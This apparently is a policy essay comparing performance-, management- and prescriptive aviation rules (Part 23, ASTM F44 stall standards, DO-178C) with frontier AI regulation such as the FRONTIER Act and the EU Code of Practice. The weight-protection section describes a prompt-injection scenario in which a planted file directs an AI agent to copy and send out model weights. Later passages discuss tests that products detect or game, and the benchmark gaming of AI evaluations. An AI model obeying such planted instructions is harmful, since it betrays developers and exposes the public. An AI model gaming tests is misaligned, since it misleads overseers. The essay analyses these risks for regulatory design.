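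An outcome rule can still exclude good solutions, depending on which outcome it names. European regulators had suggested also accepting airplanes that behave gently after going out of control. The FAA refused because such an airplane can still lose control by accident. A parachute alone would not satisfy the new sentence either, since it helps only after control has been lost. A rule requiring that occupants survive a loss of control would have allowed it. Cirrus's drooped wing might still pass, but the new sentence, read literally, gives no credit for the parachute, whereas the old system of exceptions could.

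### Tougher rules, and numbers that stayed

The FAA raised the required level of safety in two areas, loss of control and icing. The spin rule is part of the first. Another part deals with light twin-engine airplanes, which can roll out of control when one engine fails and the other keeps pulling. The draft rule would have required the airplane to stay controllable on one engine down to its stall speed. Transport Canada, the Canadian regulator, warned that a rudder large enough to achieve this might make spins more likely. The final rule requires that the airplane not tend to depart controlled flight after losing thrust on one side, and lets the manufacturer decide how to prevent it.

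The icing rule covers supercooled large drops, such as freezing drizzle, which can freeze on parts of the wing that the de-icing equipment does not protect. A manufacturer that wants approval for flight in icing must now either show that the airplane is safe in these conditions or provide a way to detect them and show that the airplane can escape them. But as of 2016 no automatic detector had been certified, so the FAA still accepted a list of visual cues in the flight manual. For manufacturers that already supplied such a list, the tougher wording may have changed little.

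The FAA kept its numerical requirements for climbing. A simple, slow landplane must still climb at a gradient of at least 8.3% after takeoff, or 8.3 feet up for every 100 feet forward. Textron, which makes Cessna and Beechcraft airplanes, wanted to move such figures out of the law. The rulemaking committee had looked for more general wording, but every version was subjective, and officials would have ended up comparing each new proposal with the old gradients. The FAA also couldn't think of a new design that would be equally safe without meeting those gradients.

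It was right to keep the climb gradients, because a climb gradient is already an outcome. The rule applies equally whether a propeller, a jet or a row of electric fans produces the climb. A number makes a rule precise, and makes it prescriptive only when the number fixes a feature of the design or the test.

Outside the areas where the FAA raised the standard, a manufacturer can still show compliance by meeting the previous version of Part 23. If engineers and officials disagree about a vague phrase in the new rule, they can go back to decades of detailed requirements that produced acceptably safe airplanes. This makes the vague phrases less risky than they look, but frontier AI has no comparable set of earlier requirements to go back to.

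### Protecting model weights

Weight theft is a good test of how the three kinds of requirement would work for AI, because nearly everyone agrees that it should be prevented. A thief who copies a model's weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards and for a fraction of what it cost to train.

Suppose legislators write the rule with human thieves in mind. Developers later give AI agents broad access to their internal computers, and an outsider learns to hide instructions in a file that an agent will read, telling it to copy the weights and send them out.

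A prescriptive rule might require developers to encrypt stored weights, give employees physical security keys and check the background of anyone with access. These measures would stop many ordinary thefts, and an inspector could verify them in a day or two. But they would do little about the agent, which is not an employee and already has access, so a developer could comply in full and still lose the weights. Encrypting the stored copy doesn't help much because the developer's servers have to decrypt the weights to run the model.

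A performance-based rule might require that an attacker with $10 million and the help of one insider be unable to copy the weights. The rule would still apply if the attacker used an AI agent, because it covers any method of copying them. Compliance would be hard to check. A developer may have had a theft without detecting it, so the authority would probably rely on hired hackers, and a test plan written before agents were common might leave out attacks that use them. The $10 million figure would also become outdated if AI made hacking cheaper, because the same budget would buy a stronger attack.

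Under a management-based rule, the developer would have to identify who might steal the weights and how, write a plan to stop them, and update the plan every year. A careful developer would add the agents to its plan at the next review or sooner, but a careless one might mention them in a paragraph and rate the risk as low, since restricting the agents would slow its research. An inspector who checked only that the plan covered agents would pass both plans.

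I​n my example, the performance-based rule copes best with the new threat, provided that someone keeps the attacker and the test up to date.

A sensible law would combine the outcome-based rule with a duty to review the threats and a short list of fixed basic requirements, such as security keys. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., 2024) offers a starting point for describing the attacker, with five tiers from amateurs to the most capable states and measures that might stop each one.

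The FRONTIER Act begins with the management-based form. The U.S. House of Representatives text requires a large developer's safety framework to cover how the developer secures unreleased weights against "unauthorized modification or transfer". The Commerce Department would also have to address this in its minimum requirements for frameworks, due within 180 days of enactment. Those requirements could be prescriptive, performance-based or both, so Congress would leave the choice to Commerce officials.

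### Benefits that outweigh the risk

Verification organizations would apply the bill's main outcome standard to the largest developers, whose safety measures would have to achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation for a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both.

In its simplest form, a model passes the test if B is greater than p × L, where B is the expected benefit, p is the probability of a catastrophe after mitigation and L is the loss it would cause. Suppose two assessors agree that a model will bring $20 billion in benefits over a year and that the relevant catastrophe would kill a million people. They value each life at $10 million, so the loss would be $10 trillion, and the model passes if the probability of catastrophe is below 0.2%. An assessor who estimates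 0.1% gets an expected loss of $10 billion and passes the model, while one who estimates 1% gets an expected loss of $100 billion and fails it.

Both estimates could be defensible, because there is no record of such catastrophes from which to calculate a rate. If ten such models were in use for a year, the chance of no catastrophe would be about 99% on the first estimate and 90% on the second, so a year without one would give the assessors very little evidence about which estimate was right.

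Assessors might also disagree about the benefits. The bill doesn't specify whether to compare the model with having no AI at all or with the best model already on sale, and the second comparison could reduce the benefit from billions to almost nothing. It does set a baseline for risk, by excluding harm from information that people could already find in a similar form outside AI models. An assessor could therefore count the full benefits of a model but only part of its risk.

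Two competent assessors would probably agree about a model that is plainly harmless, or one that readily helps amateurs make a pathogen. They could easily disagree about the models in between, where a certification scheme is most needed. Commerce could reduce this disagreement, because the bill directs it to set minimum requirements for assessments. It could specify, for example, how to count benefits or which catastrophes every assessor must consider.

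The standard has two other problems that better estimates would not fix. First, the permitted risk rises with the benefits, so a model worth $200 billion in the example could pass with a 2% chance of killing a million people, and the people who bear that risk may get little of the benefit. Second, the standard doesn't require cheap improvements once a model has passed. If the first assessor is right, a $50 million safeguard that halved the risk would prevent $5 billion in expected losses, but the developer would not have to add it.

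Aviation regulators weigh benefits and costs too, but they mostly do so when they write the rules. The FAA accepts different levels of safety for different classes of small airplane, partly because of what more safety would cost. It doesn't let a manufacturer build a riskier airplane just because customers find that airplane especially useful. A better AI standard would set a maximum probability of catastrophe and require any further safeguard whose cost is reasonable for the risk it removes. Assessors would still disagree about the probability, but they would no longer need to forecast a model's economic value to judge whether it was safe enough.

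King considers the lack of technical standards one of the bill's greatest strengths, because criteria that suit today's models will fit later ones poorly, if at all. He is right about test methods and safeguards, but the argument is much weaker for the acceptable level of risk. That level is a decision about how much danger the public should bear, and it doesn't become outdated when developers change how they train models.

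### Starting with principles and adding rules

Aviation regulation moved from detailed rules to required outcomes. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends roughly the opposite order for frontier AI. It proposes that governments start with broad principles, such as a duty to keep risks at an acceptable level, and add specific rules as they learn what works. The paper's "principles" include both performance-based and management-based requirements.

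Supporters of performance-based certification argue that a detailed rule is only useful if its author knows which behaviour makes people safer. For AI, that knowledge is limited and changes quickly, and most of it is inside the companies. A regulator that prescribed a method now might choose a bad one and would give developers little reason to look for a better one. Supporters add that regulators can judge a company's practices more easily than design them, and that the few companies at the frontier are rich enough to cope with some legal uncertainty.

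Schuett and colleagues would already write fairly specific rules about what developers must report, because it is reasonably clear what governments need to know. They would keep the requirements general for testing dangerous capabilities, since nobody has settled on good methods. Rules for securing model weights would fall in between, because the AI-specific threats are new but national security agencies have long experience of stopping spies.

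The weakest step in the argument is the claim that judging is easier than designing. The claim holds for many products, since a customer can tell that a roof leaks without knowing how to build one. But a safety framework that would fail once in a hundred years looks much like one that wouldn't, and an official needs considerable expertise to tell them apart. The proposal therefore depends on two further recommendations: close oversight by regulators and outside experts, and an urgent effort to build up expertise in government. A legislature that adopted the principles without the oversight would get something much weaker than what was proposed.

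Critics can object that vague outcomes favour the regulated firm. The firm interprets the standard first, and it knows more about its model than any official does. To enforce the standard, the government has to show that the firm's reading was unreasonable, which costs more than showing that the firm skipped a required test. Schuett and colleagues accept much of this and list accountability gaps, higher enforcement costs and possible under-compliance among the drawbacks of principles, though they also point out that firms can game detailed rules.

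Whether vagueness helps the firm depends largely on whether it can release its product before the question is resolved. An airplane manufacturer can't sell a new design until the FAA is satisfied, so doubt about the word "tendency" delays the manufacturer and costs it money. That helps explain why Air Tractor and American Champion complained about the word. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer can release its model while the assessor is still deciding, so doubt harms the developer much less and leaves the public exposed to the risk. The same vague standard would be considerably stricter if the largest developers had to wait for a favourable opinion before release.

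Regulators also need a way to turn principles into rules. The FRONTIER Act provides one by requiring Commerce to annually review its minimum requirements for frameworks. Commerce could draw on assessors' reports, since each would show how an assessor had applied the standard to a real company. Developers would have to publish these reports, but they could remove details where reasonably necessary to protect their "risk-prevention mechanisms". Officials could still see the full reports, but rival assessors and outside researchers might not see the details they would need to compare judgements.

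## Consensus standards as accepted means of compliance

An engineer can't plan a flight test from only a rule that an airplane "must not have a tendency to inadvertently depart controlled flight". The plan has to specify which manoeuvres to fly, how quickly to slow down and how far the airplane may roll before it fails the test. Since 2017 the FAA has relied mainly on consensus standards for these details. A consensus standard is a technical specification agreed by a committee of manufacturers, users, regulators and other experts. It becomes a means of compliance once the FAA accepts it.

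Committee F44 of ASTM International, a private standards body, writes standards for small airplanes. F44's standard on stalls and spins, F3180, supplies the tests for the spin rule, and the committee and the FAA have disagreed about it for years.

### A stall standard from draft to flight test

A task group drafts each ASTM standard, then a subcommittee and the main committee vote on it. ASTM International's *Balloting and Handling Negative Votes* (2026) requires at least 60% of official voters to return a ballot. The draft needs two-thirds of the votes in favour at the subcommittee and 90% at the main committee. Members must consider every negative vote, and if they find one persuasive, the item comes off the ballot for more work. To overrule a negative vote, they need a two-thirds vote and a written reason, and a separate panel of nine checks that they followed the procedure.

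F44 approved the first edition of F3180 in February 2016, ten months before the FAA announced the final rule. In the wings-level test in ASTM International's *ASTM F3180/F3180M-16* (2016), the pilot starts at least 10 knots above the stall speed and pulls back so the airplane slows by no more than one knot per second until it stalls. In the version the FAA accepts today, the pilot must be able to keep roll and heading change within 20 degrees in stalls below 25,000 feet, using the controls normally. An engineer can put that limit in a test plan, and two test pilots should usually agree on whether the airplane passed.

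Many pilots stall too low to recover, so by 2018 the committee had added a different approach, meant to reward features that help earlier, such as better warnings. *Flight Test Data Driven Development of Means of Compliance* (Kish, Wilde and Kimberlin, 2019) cites a European analysis of 57 stall and spin accidents, which found that 45 happened below 1,000 feet. ASTM International's *ASTM F3180/F3180M-18* required an airplane to meet basic stall criteria and then collect points for its stall warning, its resistance to going out of control and its safety equipment.

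The points system gave manufacturers several ways to reach the same result, but it was expensive. Kish and colleagues counted between 90 and 190 flight-test conditions, depending on the airplane and the option chosen. They reported concern in both the industry and the FAA about the cost and the danger of some tests. With FAA funding, they made 39 flights to develop an alternative that kept a points system for some characteristics and set fixed limits for others.

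ASTM began reorganising F3180 in June 2024, partly because of problems in using it. ASTM International's *ASTM WK91411* (2024) lists three ballot items with negative votes to resolve. The new edition appeared in April 2025, and the FAA accepted it in November 2026 with substantial changes, set out in its *Part 23 Accepted Means of Compliance Based on ASTM Consensus Standards* (2026). Manufacturers can now pass by demonstrating spin resistance alone, without points. They can propose parts of the points system for a particular airplane, but the FAA still doesn't accept the system for general use. The FAA also deleted the section on "descent arrest systems", which include whole-airplane parachutes, and stated that these systems do not count towards the spin rule.

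A company with a conventional single-engine airplane would start with F3264, F44's catalogue of standards, which lists F3180 under the spin rule. It would apply the FAA's changes, agree on a test plan with officials, fly the tests and submit the results.

### How long acceptance takes

In *Accepted Means of Compliance; Airworthiness Standards* (2018), the FAA accepted the first batch of 63 means of compliance, based on 30 ASTM standards. It accepted 46 of the 63 as published and 17 with its own changes.

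One of those changes restored the old 6,000-pound dividing line in a test of how quickly an airplane can roll. A level 3 or 4 airplane weighing up to 6,000 pounds has five seconds to complete the roll. A heavier one has (W + 500)/1,300 seconds, where W is its weight in pounds, up to a limit of ten. An 8,000-pound airplane gets about 6.5 seconds. None of the standards covered a powered trim system that starts moving by itself, so the FAA suggested using the old rule for that.

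| FAA notice | Time since the previous step | Treatment of the stall standard |
|---|---|---|
| May 2018 | 8 months after the rule took effect | 2016 edition accepted |
| September 2020 | 28 months | 2019 edition replaced with the 2016 one |
| March 2022 | 18 months | 2019 edition not accepted for general use |
| May 2024 | 27 months | 2021 edition accepted only in part |
| May 2025 | 12 months | No change |
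| November 2026 | 18 months | 2025 edition accepted with FAA changes |

The initial eight-month gap did little harm, because manufacturers could still use the previous version of Part 23. The later delays matter more. When ASTM changes the technical content of a standard, the FAA has to accept the new edition separately. F44 approved the catalogue's 2023 edition, ASTM International's *ASTM F3264-23* (2023), on 1 January 2023, and the FAA accepted it almost 17 months later. Acceptance of the 2025 edition took about a year.

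The FAA is right to check revisions before accepting them, because otherwise a private committee could change what counts as compliance without any official reading the change. In the Federal Register's *Accepted Means of Compliance; Airworthiness Standards* (2020), the agency reported errors in the tables that F44 used to show which requirements applied to which aircraft, and rejected all of those tables.

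Standards for new technology take the longest to gain general acceptance. In *Accepted Means of Compliance; Airworthiness Standards* (2022), the FAA declined to accept for general use two standards for electric airplanes, citing "inexperience". It gave the same reason in *Accepted Means of Compliance (MOC); Airworthiness Standards* (2024). F44 evidently disagreed, since ASTM International's *Standard Specification for Normal Category Aeroplanes Certification* (2025) lists both and is meant to list only standards "considered mature enough for general application". In November 2026 the FAA still accepted the two standards, one of which dates from 2019, only project by project.

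Acceptance can be faster. The FAA accepted standards for its new light-sport rule on 16 July 2026, according to AVweb's *FAA Accepts New MOSAIC Light-Sport Standards*. That was a year after the agency published the rule and eight days before manufacturers could start certifying airplanes under it.

### Proposing another method

Manufacturers do not have to use ASTM standards. The FAA's *Accepted Means of Compliance (MOC); Airworthiness Standards* (2025) describes conformity as "voluntary only", and section 23.2010 lets an applicant propose its own means of compliance. A manufacturer that wants a different test can now ask for it during ordinary certification instead of seeking an exception.

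An applicant still has to produce evidence that its method works and persuade officials to accept it. The FAA's *Small Airplane Issues List* (2026) warns applicants that they may need to consult the agency about the means of compliance on some subjects, including managing metal fatigue. The wait can be hard to predict. The U.S. Government Accountability Office's *Aviation Certification* (2020) found "delays and challenges" in the first reviews under the new rules, and AIN (2020) reported that the office wanted more detailed training for FAA inspectors. The manufacturers' trade association welcomed the 2020 standards but asked the FAA to "improve and standardize the acceptance process", according to AIN's *FAA Accepts Second Set of Part 23 Consensus Standards*.

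Suppose a start-up spends $3 million a month and has a test it believes is better than the ASTM one. If the FAA takes six months longer to approve the company's own test, the company spends $18 million while it waits. Most companies would use the ASTM test. A company that departs from a recognised standard may also have more trouble defending itself in court after an accident, or getting a foreign authority to approve the airplane. An optional standard can therefore become compulsory in practice for companies without a lot of time and money.

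This affects novel designs most. The FAA states that its accepted means are for "traditional part 23 airplanes, not for novel designs", so the makers of unusual airplanes have to negotiate at least some of their tests. The FAA could reduce this burden by setting itself a deadline for answering proposals. It could also publish the alternatives it accepts, with trade secrets removed, so that the next applicant doesn't have to start again.

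### Who writes the standards and who pays

F44 has about 441 members and meets twice a year for three days of technical sessions, according to ASTM International's *Committee F44*. An earlier count in AviationPros' *Setting The Standards* found 46 regulators among about 290 members, or about 16%. Membership costs $75 a year and each company gets one vote, according to GAMA's *ASTM International*. ASTM also limits the share of official votes that manufacturers can hold, so some of them are on a waiting list, according to ASTM Standardization News' *Committee Balance and Voting Requirements*.

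These rules balance the voting better than the drafting. Taking part mostly requires engineers' time, and a large manufacturer can afford to send several people who also write text between meetings, while a pilots' group might manage one volunteer. Critics of such committees worry about capture, in which regulated companies write the rules to suit themselves. F44's page gives this worry some support, since it describes the ultimate aim as reducing the regulatory burden on industry.

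The stall standard doesn't fit that criticism well. F44 wrote a test that both manufacturers and officials considered too expensive, whereas a captured committee would presumably have written an easy one. An expensive test can protect established companies from new rivals, but there is no sign that this was the motive. The parachute credit fits the criticism better because it would have suited some manufacturers, but the FAA deleted it. The main protection against capture is a regulator with enough expertise to rewrite the committee's work.

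The standards are also behind a paywall. ASTM International's *Standard Specification for Low-Speed Flight Characteristics of Aircraft* (2025), which covers stalls, is 28 pages long and costs $104. That price is negligible for a manufacturer but may matter to a pilot or journalist who wants to know how regulators judge an airplane safe. The FAA publishes its changes for free, but an instruction like "Replace 5.2.4 with" is hard to understand without the original standard.

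Standards bodies reply that sales pay for their work and that they would otherwise depend more on corporate sponsors. Courts have become less sympathetic to this argument. In 2023 a U.S. federal appeals court held that a non-profit group could post standards that the government had incorporated into law. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the public interest required free access to several harmonised standards because they form part of EU law. The American ruling may not apply to F44's standards, which the FAA accepts without writing them into its regulations. If following a standard is the only affordable way to obey a rule, the public should be able to read the standard, and the government could pay for that access.

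### Europe's AI standards and its Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act similarly states broad requirements and leaves the details to harmonised standards written by European standards bodies. Once the Commission cites a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it gets a presumption of conformity. Authorities must treat the company as complying with the requirements the standard covers, unless they can show otherwise. Companies can use another method, but they have to prove that it works.

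In 2023 the European Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for standards on high-risk AI systems by 30 April 2025. In October 2025 the two bodies were aiming for the last quarter of 2026, roughly 18 months late. They agreed that month to skip the final vote on any draft approved at the public consultation stage. The first draft to reach that stage, on quality management, reached it the same month.

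The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, which would have left companies to comply without any of the standards. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a postponement, and in May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the Council agreed to delay the rules until December 2027 for most high-risk systems and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

The 2023 request did not cover general-purpose models. For these the EU has its Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted with comments from around a thousand participants. It appeared about two months late. Its safety and security chapter, for the most capable models, contains ten commitments. Developers must:

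- write a safety framework and send the Commission a report on each model
- assess four risks in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation
- define levels of risk and decide in advance which are acceptable
- use qualified outside evaluators, with exceptions for models similar to ones already shown to be safe and for cases where the developer can't find any
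- state which attackers their security must stop, and adopt listed protections or others that achieve the same objectives
- report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm

Most of this is management-based. The chapter's firmest numbers are deadlines. It sets no limit comparable to the 20-degree limit on roll, because each developer chooses its own tests and decides how much risk is acceptable. Two developers could therefore follow the Code carefully and release models with very different levels of danger.

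Following the Code also brings a weaker legal benefit than following a harmonised standard. A developer can rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance until a standard exists, but gets no presumption of conformity. The Commission has said it will focus on whether signatories keep their commitments, and it can take those commitments into account when setting fines. A developer that follows neither must show "alternative adequate means of compliance" and can expect more requests for information. This scrutiny pressures developers to sign, much as having to negotiate with the FAA pushes manufacturers towards ASTM standards. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole Code, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, citing legal uncertainty and measures it considered to go beyond the Act.

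### American work on AI standards

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 and added a profile for generative AI in 2024. Both are management-based, meaning they tell an organisation how to find and manage risks but do not set a level of safety. They already have some legal effect in Texas, where a law in force since January 2026 gives a company a defence if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially follows the NIST profile or a similar recognised framework.

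NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025, works more closely with frontier developers. Under that earlier name, it drafted guidance on managing the misuse of powerful models. In early 2026 it published draft practices for running automated benchmark tests on language models and began an initiative on standards for AI agents. NIST has also been trying "zero drafts", in which its staff write a first version from public comments and pass it to a standards committee. This could save months of drafting, though the committee still has to agree.

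None of these documents is an accepted means of compliance in the FAA's sense, because no federal law yet sets a safety requirement for them to satisfy. The FRONTIER Act would create such a requirement. A 1995 law generally directs federal agencies to use consensus standards where practical, so the Commerce Department would have a reason to look for suitable ones when writing the bill's minimum requirements.

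### Whether AI is ready for standards

Sceptics argue that a committee can only write down good practice once it exists. F44 had decades of flight tests and accident reports to draw on, but the FAA still didn't accept an updated stall standard until 2026. AI developers have no comparable record of catastrophes, and they don't agree on how to test for the most serious risks. If a test took two years to standardise, every new model might already have the abilities it covered. The test could also do harm because developers would keep running it to satisfy officials after better tests had appeared.

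Supporters reply that companies have little reason to settle on a common method until someone asks them to, so waiting for agreement could take forever. Without a standard, each developer chooses its own test and outsiders can't compare the results. Early standards can also be provisional. The FAA lets manufacturers propose the electric propulsion standards for individual projects, which gives officials experience with them before they decide whether to accept them for general use.

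Both sides are right about different parts of the problem. Security is the area most ready for standards, because protections such as multi-factor authentication are well understood in other industries. Incident and test reporting are nearly as ready. Suppose a model completes a dangerous task in 5% of attempts. A developer that tries once will probably see it fail, while one that tries 50 times has about a 92% chance of seeing at least one success, if the attempts are independent. A standard could require developers to state how many attempts they made, which tools the model had and whether its safeguards were switched on. This requirement would be useful even if the tasks changed every few months.

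A public body should keep the dangerous tasks, and the scores at which a model becomes too risky, on a separate list that it can change quickly, because they are not ready for a slow consensus process. ASTM requires a full review of each standard every five years, which is far too long an interval for a list of AI tests. Each test should lapse after a year unless the public body decides it still works.

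## Testing whether the outcome has been met

A performance-based rule works only if passing the test is good evidence that the product is safe. Getting that evidence is easy when failures are common, because a tester can count them. It is harder when failures are rare, and harder still when a product behaves differently during the test than it does in use.

### A billion hours without a failure

Airliner rules require that any failure that would destroy the aircraft be "extremely improbable", which regulators interpret as about one in a billion flight hours (10^-9 per hour). They based this number on a rough calculation. Serious accidents had been happening about once per million flight hours, and roughly a tenth of them came from faults in the aircraft's systems, or about one per ten million hours. Regulators assumed that an airliner had about 100 ways to fail catastrophically and divided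 that rate equally among them. For the simplest single-engine piston aircraft, the traditional target is one in a million hours.

Engineers can show that hardware meets such targets by measuring the failure rates of its parts and combining them. If two independent pumps each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. Software fails when it receives an input that its designers handled wrongly, not because it wears out, so a tester would have to measure the failure rate of the whole program.

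If a program fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability that it runs for n hours without failing is e^(-λn). If a tester sees no failures in n hours, the 95% upper bound on λ is the rate at which that result would have had a 5% chance. Solving e^(-λn) = 0.05 gives a bound of about 3/n.

| Failure rate to demonstrate | Failure-free hours needed | Time with 100 copies running day and night |
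|---|---|---|
| One in 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 30 hours |
| One in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 4 months |
| One in 10 million hours | 30 million | 34 years |
| One in a billion hours | 3 billion | 3,400 years |

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered one way around this, which was to fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate from how fast the program improves. They applied it to data from six experimental programs, with a target failure probability of 10^-9 on a ten-hour flight. Even if the trend held perfectly, finding the last bug that had to be fixed to reach the target would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

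Another idea was to have separate teams write several versions of a program and use the majority result. This would work like the two pumps if the versions failed independently, but programmers tend to make mistakes in the same difficult parts of a problem. Showing that the versions do fail independently would require as much testing as before.

Butler and Finelli found an exception where a system receives one input a day and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second. They could then test it to the same standard in about 16 months. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) also argued that engineers can measure reliability in some cases, and that in those cases, engineers who only follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

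AI models partly fit the exception, because a developer can run thousands of test conversations at once. Three million conversations without a failure would bound the failure rate at one in a million. But a service that handled a billion conversations a day could still have 1,000 failures a day at that rate. The bound also holds only if the test conversations resemble real ones. This is harder to ensure for an AI model than for an autopilot facing turbulence, because people trying to misuse a model search for inputs that make it fail.

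### How aviation certifies software

Regulators responded by giving up on a failure rate for software. They rely instead on DO-178C, a 2011 standard from the American body RTCA that sets out how a company must develop and check its code. The number of objectives depends on how much harm a failure could do. Software whose failure could destroy the aircraft (level A) has 71 objectives, while software whose failure would have minor effects (level D) has 26.

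The developer writes down what the software must do, breaks this into detailed requirements, writes code to meet them and tests the code against them. Engineers must be able to trace the code back to the requirements, which helps them find functions that nobody asked for. They also measure how much of the code their tests exercise. At level A, they have to show that each condition in a decision can change the result on its own. If the software allows reverse thrust only when the wheels are turning and the throttle is at idle, one pair of tests must differ only in whether the wheels are turning, and another only in whether the throttle is at idle.

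A performance-based requirement for the aircraft therefore becomes a set of process requirements for its software. None of the checks produces a failure rate. Levy and Perl (2026) write in *Bounding the Black Box* that no recorded commercial crash has been attributed to a failure of software certified under DO-178C. At best, this is true in a narrow sense. On the Boeing 737 MAX, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of faulty readings from a single sensor, and two crashes killed 346 people. The software did what its requirements specified, but the requirements were dangerous. DO-178C is good at finding code that doesn't match its specification, but much weaker at finding a bad specification.

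### Neural networks on aircraft

Engineers train a neural network on examples instead of writing its code from requirements, so they can't trace any particular parameter to a requirement. Measuring how much of the network the tests exercise doesn't help either. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage.

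The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) began with general guidance based mainly on "learning assurance", which extends the checks to the data and the training. An applicant defines the conditions in which the network will operate, shows that the data represent them, trains the network on the ground and tests it on separate data. The applicant then freezes the network and shows that moving it to the aircraft's computer hasn't changed its behaviour.

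EASA also wants a limit on how much worse the network could do on new data. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, gives a simple one. If engineers test a network on 10,000 independent images, they can be 95% confident that its true error rate is at most 1.2 percentage points above the measured one. This is useful for a system that advises a pilot, but far too loose to establish a rate of one in a billion.

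EASA therefore restricts what a network can be used for. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it will initially refuse machine learning in software at the two most critical levels, A and B.

The FAA started with individual applications instead. In an early one, Collins Aerospace used a small neural network to suggest a cruising altitude. Collins chose a function at level D, where the pilot makes the decision and a bad suggestion would do little harm. It gave the FAA details of the network, the training data and the test results, and the two agreed on a means of compliance for that function.

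The formal rules are taking longer. EASA published its first proposal in November 2025, covering systems that assist people or work with them. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that, as of September 2026, the agency still had to respond to the comments. A second proposal will adapt the rules to particular parts of aviation. EASA (2026) also published draft guidance in June. According to Ryan, it extends the agency's work to reinforcement learning and to systems with more automation.

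Manufacturers are also waiting for an industry standard, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. EUROCAE, a European aviation standards body, and its American counterpart SAE International set up a joint committee in 2019 to write it. EUROCAE once gave 31 December 2025 as the target date. By August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) were aiming for June 2026. In early December 2026 the standard was still a draft, and EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the committee's web page, gave a target of 31 December 2026, with supporting documents due in mid-2027. The delay is inconvenient for manufacturers but not very dangerous, because an aircraft system without an accepted means of compliance does not fly.

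Mathematical proof is another option for very small networks. Researchers have verified properties of a collision-avoidance system whose networks have 300 neurons each, but the computation grows too quickly with network size for this to work on much larger ones. Levy and Perl propose instead that an authority choose an acceptable failure probability and a range of operating conditions, and that a tool estimate the failure rate statistically by making small random changes to inputs. On the small networks, the tool's estimates were within 1% of the exact answers.

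The proposal sensibly separates the political decision about acceptable risk from the measurement of risk. But the tool estimates rare failures by fitting a bell curve to the results, so its estimates depend on the curve remaining accurate far from most of the data. It also doesn't cover deliberate attacks.

### Volkswagen's emissions test

All of these methods assume that a product behaves the same way in a test as in use, which Volkswagen's diesel cars did not. American rules limited the cars to 0.07 grams of nitrogen oxides per mile, a performance-based requirement that instruments could easily check.

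Laboratories checked compliance with emissions limits by running a car on rollers through a published sequence of speeds. On rollers, the car's wheels turn but its steering wheel stays still. Volkswagen's software used clues like this to recognise the test and turn on the full emissions controls. On the road, the software reduced them, and emissions rose to as much as 40 times the limit. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

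Road tests revealed the problem, which was not detected in the official test. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, paid West Virginia University to measure the emissions of three diesel cars on ordinary roads with portable instruments. In results published in 2014, one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and another five to 20 times, while a BMW mostly stayed within it. Volkswagen blamed technical faults for more than a year. It admitted the truth in September 2015, after regulators refused to approve its 2016 diesels.

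Manufacturers can also tune a product to a test without breaking the law. The same research group found that in 2001 new European cars emitted about 9% more carbon dioxide on the road than in official tests, and in 2015 about 42% more. Much of the growing gap came from manufacturers exploiting loose test procedures, for example by preparing the test car to roll more easily.

From 2017 the EU required new diesel models to pass road tests as well as laboratory tests. Results vary more on the road, so regulators initially allowed 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides. The road tests were an improvement even with this looser limit, because the laboratory tests had been a poor measure of emissions on the road.

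### What tests of frontier models can show

One verified success in a test is enough to prove that a model can do something dangerous. A failure is much weaker evidence that it cannot, because the model might have succeeded with more time, better tools or a different prompt.

*More compute, more capability*, a study by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), measures how the computing budget affects a model's test performance. It estimates the length of cybersecurity task, in human working time, that a model can complete 80% of the time. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increased this length from about two hours to about 14. Models that completed one exercise, which would take an expert around 20 hours, needed at least 30 million tokens to do so. The extra budget didn't help on a health benchmark, where every model's performance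 levelled off within its usual budget.

A rule such as "the model must be unable to complete this attack" is incomplete unless it states a budget for running the model. The right budget also changes, because the cost of running models falls, and a criminal gang may soon be able to afford an attack that only a government can afford today. AISI recommends reporting how the score changes as the budget grows. If the score is still rising when the test ends, it is a lower bound on what the model can do.

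Levy and Perl cite a finding that small changes in phrasing can make leading models switch between refusing and complying with harmful requests 5% to 20% of the time. If the law required a model to refuse 95% of such requests, whether it passed could depend on who wrote the questions. An assessor could reduce this problem by drawing many versions of each question at random and keeping them secret.

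Tests can also become too easy. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, uses a measure called the time horizon, which is usually the length of task that a model completes half the time. In early 2026, it estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours on software tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave the 95% confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours, partly because the test had few tasks hard enough to challenge the model. If the law set a limit of 24 hours, this test could not have shown whether the model exceeded it.

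A LessWrong post, *How to game the METR plot*, complained that an important range of the test had only 14 tasks, so one or two extra successes could noticeably raise a model's score. It added that many of those tasks were of kinds developers were already training models to do. That training can produce real skill, but a high score is then weaker evidence of skills the developers didn't train.

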